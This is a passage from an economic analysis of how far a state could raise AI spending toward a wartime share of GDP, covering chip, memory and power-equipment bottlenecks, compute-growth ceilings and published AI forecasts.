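A shared danger makes agreement more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose research raises the risk of a disaster for both, and suggests that the model may also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is high enough compared with the gains, each side wants to stop if the other does. They stop at a predictable point if each can see the other's actions immediately. When detection is slow, both may continue forever, and they always do if trust is low enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

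In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that detection is hard for AI because military and civilian AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards for telling the two apart.

The United States and China planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit in September 2026, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone can develop AI, and Trump said just after the summit that the United States would not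 be "putting on brakes." An agreement strong enough to prevent a spending race looks unlikely for now, but the talks suggest that neither leader sees the contest as a fight for survival.

A state that fell behind could also attack its rival's program. If the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, halving the rival's effective effort helps as much as doubling your own. Doubling its AI spending many times over would cost China hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while hacking or sabotaging American data centers might cost far less. Mueller notes that victims often cannot prove who carried out a covert attack, which makes such attacks hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Sabotage could still increase spending, because an attack that the victim traced to its rival might be the kind of shock that starts a mobilization.

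### A race too short to reach its peak

An AI race might also end before spending rose very far. If AI investment started at 2.5 percent of GDP and rose at the American wartime rate of about 1.3 percentage points a month, it would reach about 26 percent after the 18 months of Gan's scenario and average only about 14 percent over the period.

The government would have even less time if it waited for proof. Progress in Gan's scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so the labs need 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish. A state that began to mobilize at the halfway point could raise its spending by about 4 percent of GDP before the race ended, but could not turn much of that money into working data centers by then.

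A state could avoid this by starting years earlier, but it would then have to ask for wartime sacrifices while the danger was still a forecast. Britain was in that position in 1938, and it spent 7 percent of its national income on the military.

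## What a state could buy with a wartime share of GDP

Forty percent of American GDP is about $13 trillion a year. In November 2026, Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, reported quarterly sales of $115.8 billion, or about $463 billion a year at that rate. A government that raised a wartime share of GDP could spend about 28 times what all of Nvidia's customers now pay the company. The computing power it got would depend on how quickly the makers of chips and power equipment could increase production.

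### Soldiers, weapons and converted factories

War budgets bought weapons, but they also paid millions of soldiers. Harrison calculated how much each country spent on munitions for every unit of military pay:

| | 1940 | 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Soviet Union | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.9 | – |

In 1942, the United States spent $3.90 on munitions for each dollar of military pay. By 1944 this had fallen to $2.40, because the armed forces had grown to more than 11 million people. Germany spent more on military pay than on munitions in 1941 and 1942.

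Wartime governments could easily expand spending on military pay, since they could draft people with no special skills and train them in months. AI has no comparable use for unskilled labor. A state could hire many more researchers if it could find them, but they would need scarce chips for their experiments. AI systems can now do part of the research, but they run on the same chips.

American production of combat munitions also rose more than eightfold in two years, from $4.5 billion in 1941 to $38 billion in 1943. Harrison cites these figures from Raymond Goldsmith of the War Production Board, who estimated each year's output at 1944 prices.

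Much of this output came from factories that had made something else. A car company already had machine tools, managers and workers who knew mass production. Conversion still took time, and some weapons needed new plants. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach about one aircraft an hour until 1944. The Soviet Union prepared for conversion before the war by giving defense orders to civilian factories, which could then switch quickly when Germany invaded.

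A car factory cannot switch to making AI chips or the machines that make them. Only the few factories that already make other advanced chips can convert.

### How many more chips factories could make

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. It is already converting equipment to new uses, much as factories do in wartime. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), managers described refitting machines that made 5-nanometer chips to make newer 3-nanometer ones. TSMC also moves production between chip generations as demand changes.

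Less chip production is left to convert to AI than there was two years ago. In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated in *Situational Awareness* that AI used less than 10 percent of TSMC's most advanced production, so AI output could have grown about tenfold without a new factory. By the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which covers AI chips and other powerful processors, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones another 22 percent.

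If TSMC had switched all its other production to high-performance computing chips, it could have made about 50 percent more of them. The gain might be smaller, because some of its older factories cannot make such chips. For AI chips alone, the gain might be larger, because a state could also replace the ordinary processors included in the 66 percent. TSMC's factories were running at 96.6 percent of capacity, according to S&P Global (2026), so it has almost no idle plant.

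Any large increase therefore requires new factories. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Developing a new generation of chips and bringing it to mass production takes five to seven years.

TSMC is expanding much faster than before. Its capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 percent a year, according to 박 (2026), *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean account of its October earnings call. The company plans $60 billion to $64 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025. It expects to double its output of 2-nanometer chips, the newest kind, in 2027, according to 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

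Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that in October TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44 percent but left its capital budget unchanged. A company has good reason to be careful, because it will still own its factories if the boom ends. A government could remove that risk by promising to buy the output, much as the US government protected defense contractors in 1940.

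But a guarantee would take years to produce chips, and it could not absorb close to $13 trillion, which is about 200 times TSMC's yearly capital spending. The factories also depend on specialized machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography systems that print the most advanced chips. In July, TSMC expected no bottlenecks in its expansion because it had arranged its equipment well in advance. By October, 박 reports, it was describing the equipment supply as tight.

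### Memory, packaging and electricity

An AI processor also needs fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging plants then join the memory to the processor. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected memory and packaging to limit AI chip production in the short run, because both are more specialized than ordinary chipmaking and have less existing capacity to convert, but he thought they would be easier to expand. TSMC is spending 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget on packaging, testing and related work.

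The finished chips need a data center and electricity, and the electricity takes longer to supply. A data center can be built quickly. Berg and Ho note that Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive for a similar project.

| What AI needs | Main suppliers | Time to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | 3–5 years for a new factory at full output |
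| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years for new factories |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Less than for a chip factory |
| Data center buildings | Many construction firms | 4–16 months for the fastest projects |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | 3 years or more |
| Grid connections | Local utilities and grid operators | Up to 7 years |
| Electricians | Unions, employers and trade schools | 4–5 years for an apprenticeship |

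The shortage of gas turbines is the best documented. The American company GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract in July, nearly six years of production at its current rate (GE Vernova 2026). Siemens Energy had another 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi 35 (Jaffe 2026). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Customers now pay to hold a place in the queue for gas turbines. At an investor conference, GE Vernova (2026) described buyers putting down 20 to 25 percent of a turbine's price before arranging construction or fuel. The company expects that by the end of 2026 it will be mostly sold out through 2030. *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports waits of three years or more at Siemens Energy.

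Manufacturers are responding to the shortage. GE Vernova plans to raise production from 20 gigawatts a year to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Siemens Energy now expects the world to add 110 to 120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, up from its earlier forecast of 90 to 100 (S&P Global, 2026, *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand*).

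Production of transformers, which raise or lower voltage, is expanding on a similar schedule. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030. A plant in North Carolina is doubling its capacity to 420 transformers a year, and Industrial Info expects the extra production to start in 2028 at the earliest.

A state in a hurry could use other sources of power, such as solar panels with batteries, but it would still need transformers, electricians and usually a grid connection.

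### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC plans to build 13 new chip and packaging factories in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere over the next several years, according to 张's Chinese account of the October call, *台积电法说会*. Its second Arizona factory should start mass production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than first planned. TSMC has promised to invest a total of $265 billion in Arizona, but Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

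TSMC's foreign factories also cost more to run. The company expects them to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. A government in an existential race would pay the extra cost, but it could not quickly replace the engineers and suppliers in Taiwan.

TSMC's know-how gives it strong bargaining power. It has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory, but insists on running any factory it takes part in. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, describes the company as increasingly open about this power.

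A Chinese attack on Taiwan is one of the events most likely to make the United States mobilize, and it could also cut off most of the chips the mobilization would need. The country would then have only its existing computers and the chips it could make in Arizona, much as Japan had to manage without bauxite imports in 1944.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how much computing power a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo could assemble by the end of 2027. They measured chips in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and training runs in arithmetic operations. Their calculation goes as follows:

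1. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP, or $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's budget at the peak of Apollo was 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.
2. A project with the larger budget spends $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware.
3. One dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second at first, and this improves by 30 percent a year.
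4. The project runs all its chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed, and less precise arithmetic doubles the number of operations.

The total is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Berg and Ho checked this by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers. If one project controlled nearly all of the country's AI chips, it would have 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. A training run of that size would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's and put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend.

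Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They concluded that power would not become a bottleneck before chips did, because developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

This may be too optimistic. The listed assumptions seem to give 7.4 gigawatts only if the chips draw 40 percent of their full power. But a chip running at 40 percent of its maximum speed can still use most of its rated power while it waits for data. The project could therefore need up to 18.5 gigawatts, about twice the new gas capacity planned for 2027.

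Berg and Ho name several other reasons for caution. They ignore the effect of a huge new buyer on prices. A conflict over Taiwan might stop Nvidia from delivering chips. Developers normally work up to a large training run through a series of smaller experiments, and these take time. Berg and Ho also do not predict that the project will happen.

Private spending on data centers and computing equipment is now more than three times the $244 billion a year in the estimate. A government project of that size would achieve more by combining the companies' computers than by buying its own. Berg and Ho calculated that this step by itself would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equivalent to about a year of progress.

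### Why a crash program may not need a wartime budget

Even during the Second World War, the United States spent only about a hundredth as much on the atomic bomb as on its whole war effort. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts peak spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo at about 0.4 percent of GDP each. Berg and Ho's figure for Apollo is probably higher because they count all of NASA.

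Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have devoted 40 percent of GDP to nuclear physics in 1932 and still had no bomb by 1935. Scientists had not yet divided the problem into tasks, such as separating uranium isotopes, that many teams could work on at once. By 1942 they had, so more money could speed up the work.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached that stage. This is less of an obstacle now, because companies have repeatedly turned more computing power into better models. But a state could still reach a point where its researchers had too few useful ideas for experiments to use all their chips, especially if it increased its computing power suddenly.

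### Aschenbrenner's projections and what has happened since

In 2024, Aschenbrenner projected how world AI investment and its demand for chips and power would grow:

| | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment per year | $150 billion | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $8 trillion |
| Chips made per year (H100-equivalents) | 5–10 million | Tens of millions | 100 million | Hundreds of millions |
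| Share of TSMC's advanced output (percent) | 5–10 | 25 | 100 | 400* |
| Power needed, as share of US electricity (percent) | 1–2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

\* Four times TSMC's 2024 capacity.

Investment has grown faster than he expected. The six largest American investors alone are probably spending well above $500 billion a year on AI. AI's share of TSMC's advanced production has probably also passed 25 percent, since high-performance computing now brings in about two thirds of the company's revenue.

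He was too optimistic about power plants. He thought companies could build efficient gas plants in about two years, but they may now wait longer than that just for the turbines.

Aschenbrenner also expected power to be a tighter limit than chips. In October 2026, TSMC reported that demand for chips still exceeded supply, even after accounting for its customers' finances and access to electricity. It had sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and data center construction. TSMC benefits from convincing investors that demand is strong, but its full factories support the claim. Chips and power are now both in short supply, and which is the tighter limit depends on the site and the year.

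His figures also show roughly where $13 trillion would stop buying more chips. In 2024, he put TSMC's advanced production at about 400,000 wafers a month. A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips, and each one yields about 35 H100s. If the company had made nothing else, it could have produced

400,000 × 12 × 35 = 168 million H100-equivalents a year.

An H100 cost about $25,000, or roughly $50,000 including its share of the rest of the data center. At that price, $13 trillion would have bought 260 million chips. The supply of chips would have run out before the money did, even if TSMC had switched all its phone and computer processor production to AI chips.

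Power would have been a problem much earlier. At Aschenbrenner's assumption of one kilowatt per chip, 168 million chips need 168 gigawatts, which is about a third of average American electricity generation and more than all the gas turbine capacity that Siemens Energy expects the world to add in a year. Newer chips do more work per wafer, dollar and watt, so the same budget would buy more computing power today, but it would still pay for far more chips than the factories could make in a year.

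### How higher prices use up the money

When a government spends more than suppliers can absorb, prices rise. How much they rise depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent.

Let p be the price, q the quantity and e the elasticity. If e stays constant, q grows in proportion to pᵉ. Total spending s is price times quantity, so it grows in proportion to p¹⁺ᵉ. Combining the two gives

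q ∝ s^(e/(1+e))

If spending rises 20-fold, as it would from 2 to 40 percent of GDP, the results are:

| Elasticity | Quantity multiplied by | Price multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 1.8 |

For 20 times the money, the state gets less than three times as much computing power if the elasticity is 0.5, and more than seven times as much if it is 2.

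In the first few months, more spending barely increases supply because factories are already full. Over a year or two, companies can refit machines, add shifts and finish more data centers. After three to five years they can open new chip factories.

GE Vernova's plans give a rough idea of how supply elasticity rises with time. In the first half of 2026, its new turbine orders were priced more than 20 percent above those of late 2025. It plans to raise production by 20 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2030, which suggests an elasticity of about 1 after two years and 2.5 after four. The true values could be lower, because price rises before late 2025 may also have encouraged the expansion. They could also be higher, because customers ordered a more expensive mix of equipment. The response to a small price change is also weak evidence of what would happen if spending rose 20-fold.

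TSMC has so far relied less on price to decide who gets its chips. Its gross margin was 62.3 percent in late 2025, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and rose to 67.7 percent in mid-2026, partly because its costs fell and its factories ran fuller. Morningstar expects TSMC to raise prices in 2027. A government bidding with trillions of dollars would give it a reason to raise them much further.

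The scarcest input limits how much of the others a state can use. Suppose a country could triple its supply of chips in three years but only double its supply of power. It could run only twice as many chips of the same kind, and extra spending would raise the price of electricity and turbines. It could put the remaining chips in countries with spare power, but Aschenbrenner warns that a foreign government might seize them or steal the models.

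Paying more for the same chips would mostly increase suppliers' profits, whereas wartime spending moved labor and materials into war work. Nvidia already kept $65.3 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly sales as net income. A state could cap prices or tax excess profits, as wartime governments did, and get the same chips at a lower net cost, but it would have much less power over profits in Taiwan and South Korea.

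AI spending could thus reach 40 percent of GDP while using a much smaller share of the country's workers and factories than the Second World War did. The formula also assumes that technology does not improve. If each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, as Berg and Ho assume, the state would get more computing power each year even if its spending stayed flat.

### What priority orders can and cannot do

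The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorizes priority orders, such as those with a DX rating, which spare the government from outbidding other customers. Berg and Ho report that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Manhattan Project had a similar privilege, an AAA priority rating.

Priority orders could quickly move a lot of equipment to AI. Data centers account for only about 20 percent of the capacity that GE Vernova has under contract. If the same share applies to current production, data centers receive about 4 of the 20 gigawatts the company produces each year. A government that took the company's entire output could give data centers five times as much. Total turbine production would not increase, though, and the company's other customers in 26 countries would have to wait.

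The government could also redirect electricity from existing power plants. Berg and Ho consider expanding two large data center sites in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, to 7.4 gigawatts each. The extra power would be less than 3 percent of generating capacity in Texas and about 6 percent in Pennsylvania. They suggest requisitioning it under the Defense Production Act, but Congress let the law's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the government would have to buy the electricity.

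The act also lets the government use loans, grants and promises to buy to get companies to expand production, and this power matters more in a long race. It could make supply more elastic by getting factories started before private customers are ready to commit. But a chip factory ordered in 2027 would produce few chips before 2030.

None of these powers reaches factories in Taiwan, South Korea or Germany. Washington could put pressure on foreign suppliers, since chipmakers everywhere rely on American equipment and software, but those suppliers also have customers and governments of their own. A priority order can move experienced electricians and chip engineers from other jobs, but it can't increase their number.

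A state would get far more for its money by preparing early, as the Soviet Union did when it gave defense orders to civilian factories. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that 100 gigawatts of gas power plants would cost about $100 billion, so a 25 percent deposit would be about $25 billion, less than 0.1 percent of US GDP. Turbines now cost more, but a government could still reserve years of production for a tiny fraction of a wartime budget.

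## What a wartime ceiling implies for the growth of AI compute

AI compute has grown quickly in part because spending on it has grown much faster than GDP. That can continue only until spending reaches its ceiling as a share of GDP. After that, compute grows only as fast as GDP growth and falling computing prices allow.

### From a share of GDP to a number of years

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, multiplies three quantities to get the effective compute in a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. They are the dollars spent, the operations each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the software. Because the quantities multiply, their growth rates add up. The same reasoning works for a country's total AI investment, which is GDP times the share of GDP that goes to AI. Leaving software aside,

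growth of compute = growth of the share + growth of GDP + growth of operations per dollar

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity grows in a year, so spending that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. When the share reaches its ceiling, the first term on the right falls to zero.

Let s be the present share, c the ceiling, and g(I) and g(Y) the growth rates of AI investment and GDP. The number of years until the ceiling is

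T = ln(c / s) / (g(I) − g(Y))

Suppose the share starts at 2 percent, GDP grows by 5 percent a year in dollars, and AI investment grows by 110 percent. The share then doubles every year. With a ceiling of 40 percent,

T = ln 20 / (0.742 − 0.049) = 4.3 years.

The table adds slower growth and two lower ceilings. Five percent of GDP is roughly what a Cold War budget would leave for AI after covering today's military spending, and 13 percent is a little below the American peak in the Korean War.

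| Ceiling (percent of GDP) | Room for growth | Share doubles yearly | Share grows 50% a year | Share grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 times | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| 13 | 6.5 times | 2.7 years | 4.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 40 | 20 times | 4.3 years | 7.4 years | 13.4 years |

A factor of 20 is 1.3 orders of magnitude, which is not much by the standards of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at five times a year, and at that pace it grows 20-fold in less than two years.

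Uncertainty about the wartime peaks hardly affects how long the share can grow before it reaches the ceiling. If the share doubles every year, replacing 40 percent with Japan's 76 percent adds eleven months, and starting from 2.5 percent instead of 2 takes off four months. The speed of the increase matters more, and there is a precedent for growth at least as fast as doubling every year. The American military burden rose from 2 to 42 percent of GDP between 1940 and 1943, roughly the same 20-fold increase in three years.

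### How far the ceiling moves a forecast

A higher ceiling brings an AI milestone forward only if the milestone needs more compute than can be bought before spending reaches the lower ceiling. The next table shows how many years annual purchases of compute would take to reach 10, 100 and 1,000 times their present level. It assumes that the share doubles every year until it reaches the ceiling, that GDP grows by 5 percent a year, and that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, as Berg and Ho assume. Purchases therefore grow 2.7-fold a year before the share reaches the ceiling and by 37 percent a year afterwards.

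| Compute bought per year | Ceiling of 5 percent | 13 percent | 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 4.5 years | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 100 times | 11.9 years | 8.8 years | 5.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 19.3 years | 16.2 years | 12.6 years |

A tenfold increase in compute would arrive as soon under a ceiling of 13 percent of GDP as under one of 40 percent. For increases beyond about a hundredfold, a ceiling of 40 percent instead of 5 brings the date forward by 6.7 years, the maximum difference, because an economy growing at the slower pace needs that long to make up a factor of eight. The difference would shrink to about three years if higher demand raised prices and the supply elasticity were 1, since eight times the money would then buy only 2.8 times the compute.

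Better software could shrink it further. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so a given amount of computing does work that would have taken 3.5 times as much a year earlier. If that continued after spending hit its ceiling, developers could make up a factor of eight in 1.3 years.

But researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a ceiling on spending may slow software too. Whitfill and his coauthors use a standard model from growth economics in which the progress of algorithms, A, depends on the compute available for experiments, E:

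dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The β term accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, so halving compute growth also halves software progress. Under this assumption, software cannot make up for a low ceiling, and the gap is again the full 6.7 years.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluator METR. An AI model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI model completes half the time. They find that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. In the example above, reaching the ceiling cuts the logarithmic growth rate of compute by about 70 percent, so time horizons would take more than three times as long to double.

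They checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. A linear fit between the logarithms of compute and time horizon, with the same slope for every model family and benchmark, explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. The gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

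One forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow after about 2028, puts AI handling month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR reported in November 2026 that they were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, they would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the second half of 2027, before even the 2029 date.

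The acceleration also counts against strict proportionality. For the model to explain it, compute growth would have had to rise from fivefold to more than twentyfold a year, and neither spending nor chip performance has grown nearly that fast. Something else probably contributed, perhaps the research that AI systems now do. By design, the model excludes a "software-only singularity," in which AI systems keep improving software without more computers. If that happened, the spending ceiling would matter much less.

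### The ceilings that forecasters have assumed

Published forecasts mostly set a ceiling on spending for a single training run rather than on total investment, which is far larger. A leading training run costs about $500 million in computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Americans spend $840 billion a year on data centers and computing equipment, but most of that goes to running models for customers, to experiments, to ordinary computing and to buildings that will last many years.

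The best-known ceiling comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI means transformative AI). Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reproduces the relevant passages. Cotra assumed that spending on computation for one training run could reach at most "~1% of the GDP of the largest country." She based this on two large technology projects, not on total war spending. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7 percent of a year's GDP over five years, and Apollo cost 3.6 percent over its four peak years. Those totals average 0.3 and 0.9 percent a year, so her ceiling is slightly above Apollo's yearly cost.

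Cotra also worked out how quickly a company could approach the ceiling:

1. The largest technology companies each held $50 billion to more than $100 billion in cash, and their market values were around $1 trillion.
2. A company might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for a sufficiently promising project.
3. By about 2040, an AI company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.
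4. The whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, which leaves about $100 billion for that run.
5. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending on the largest run would double about every two years.

Her figure for 2025 was about twice the actual amount, if the $500 million estimate from early 2026 is right. She was too cautious about what companies could afford. Five of them will probably invest an average of over $160 billion each in 2026 alone. This covers everything they build, not one project, but it shows that companies can raise such sums well before 2040.

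Davidson's ceiling is about three times higher, because he uses 1 percent of *world* GDP, or roughly $1 trillion for one run. He expected global spending on AI computing to double about every three years once investors and governments recognized AI's potential. He based that rate partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime, but he did not use wartime spending to set his ceiling. In 2023 he put AI investment in the tens of billions of dollars. At his rate, it would be less than $200 billion in 2026, but actual spending has been several times that.

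Davidson also separates total spending on AI chips from the fraction that goes into the largest training run. This fraction can rise even when total spending cannot. He thought developers could raise it about threefold a year, and that it had room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in 2023 and would have room for a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. A ceiling on total investment might therefore not slow the largest training runs for several years. A run costing one percent of American GDP, or about $325 billion, would be some 650 times as expensive as a leading run today. It would take a fifth of the country's AI investment for the year under a national ceiling of 5 percent of GDP, and a fortieth under a ceiling of 40 percent.

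Professional forecasters expected much less. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 31 or 32 "superforecasters," forecasters with strong records in earlier contests, answered the questions relevant to Cotra's model. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, with the cost then doubling every 8.4 years. That implies about $300 million in 2050, less than developers were paying by early 2026. Many of the forecasters had simply added a modest amount to current costs.

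| Source | What it limits or predicts | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | One training run | About $300 million in 2050 |
| Cotra, 2020 | One training run | 1% of the largest country's GDP |
| Davidson, 2023 | One training run | 1% of world GDP |
| Berg and Ho, 2025 | One national project, per year | 0.8% of US GDP |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Total AI investment, no ceiling | $8 trillion in 2030, about 20% of US GDP |

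Assumptions about spending can move a forecast by years or decades, depending on the model. Hadshar reports that replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, and that slower growth in spending was the largest cause. In Davidson's model, faster growth in spending as a share of world GDP brought the date forward by only about two years. His simulations usually reached AI that could do all cognitive work before any training run hit the spending ceiling, so the ceiling's exact level made little difference.

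None of these forecasts treats 40 percent of GDP as a limit. In most of them, either AI transforms the economy or chips run short long before spending would reach a wartime share of GDP.

### Whether AI could pay for a higher share

An AI system that does useful work adds to the next year's output, unlike a tank. If AI raises GDP, a country can spend a larger share of it on AI and still have as much left for everything else.

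Davidson's model allows a rough estimate. Suppose AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks and workers move to the rest. Each remaining task then gets more labor, and GDP rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its earlier level. If AI investment takes the same fraction x of the larger GDP, everything else gets

(1 − x) × 1/(1 − x) = 1,

exactly what it had before. An economy that had automated 40 percent of its tasks could thus spend 40 percent of GDP on AI without any fall in civilian living standards. Davidson thinks the gain could be as large as 1/(1 − x)³ if AI does the automated tasks in much greater quantity than people did. Growth in output played the same part in the American war effort.

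The difficulty is timing, because investment comes before the output it makes possible. Let ρ be the extra output that a dollar of AI equipment produces in a year, and δ the fraction of the equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. If investment I grows steadily at the rate g, the stock of equipment settles at I/(g + δ). Its output covers the cost of new investment only if

ρ ≥ g + δ

Suppose equipment loses a fifth of its value each year. To avoid reducing consumption, each dollar of equipment has to add about 25 cents a year to output if investment grows at 5 percent, along with GDP, and about 90 cents if investment doubles every year. Few investments return that much so quickly. A crash program would therefore require people to consume less at first, as they did in the war, even if it eventually made them richer.

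A government also receives only part of the gain. American taxes at all levels take about a quarter of GDP, so to recover its spending through higher tax revenue, the government would need returns four times as high, or about a dollar a year per dollar of equipment even at the slower rate. It could increase its share by raising tax rates or owning the AI systems. The question is hypothetical so far, because the buildout has added very little to US GDP.

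Faster GDP growth would also delay when investment reaches the ceiling. In the earlier example, investment grew by 110 percent a year and reached 40 percent of GDP in 4.3 years. If GDP grew by 23 percent a year instead of 5, reaching that share would take 5.6 years, and 40 percent of GDP would be worth far more dollars by then.

Dependence on profits can also lower the ceiling. Wartime governments bought aircraft without needing them to earn money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut investment if AI does not bring in enough revenue, at a time when many businesses are struggling to adopt it. A state in an existential race could keep spending after private investors gave up, but it would bear the full cost without the growth expected to pay for it.

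### Epoch AI's $25 trillion

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, represents AI as an investment that pays for itself. Investment in chips, factories, data centers and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more kinds of work and lets the economy run more "digital workers." Their work raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

The model then calculates how much a benevolent planner would have the world invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, counting future consumption for less than present consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what AI will be able to do. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports a result of $25 trillion for 2025, which was 24 percent of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate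 data centers.

Most of the potential return on AI investment comes from the value of human labor. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI produce much of what they produce. If that were worth $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion would pay off as long as it brought full automation forward by more than six months. The supply of digital workers can also grow much faster than the human population. In the model, output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.

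Potlogea and Ho do not believe the figure as it stands. The same simulation predicts economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They built the model for qualitative insight, and they tested several reasons why real investors might spend less:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. Adding this barely changed investment in 2025.
- Investors do not know how much work AI can take over. Potlogea and Ho gave them a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks. Together with the first change, this cut the best level of investment to about 15 percent of world output.

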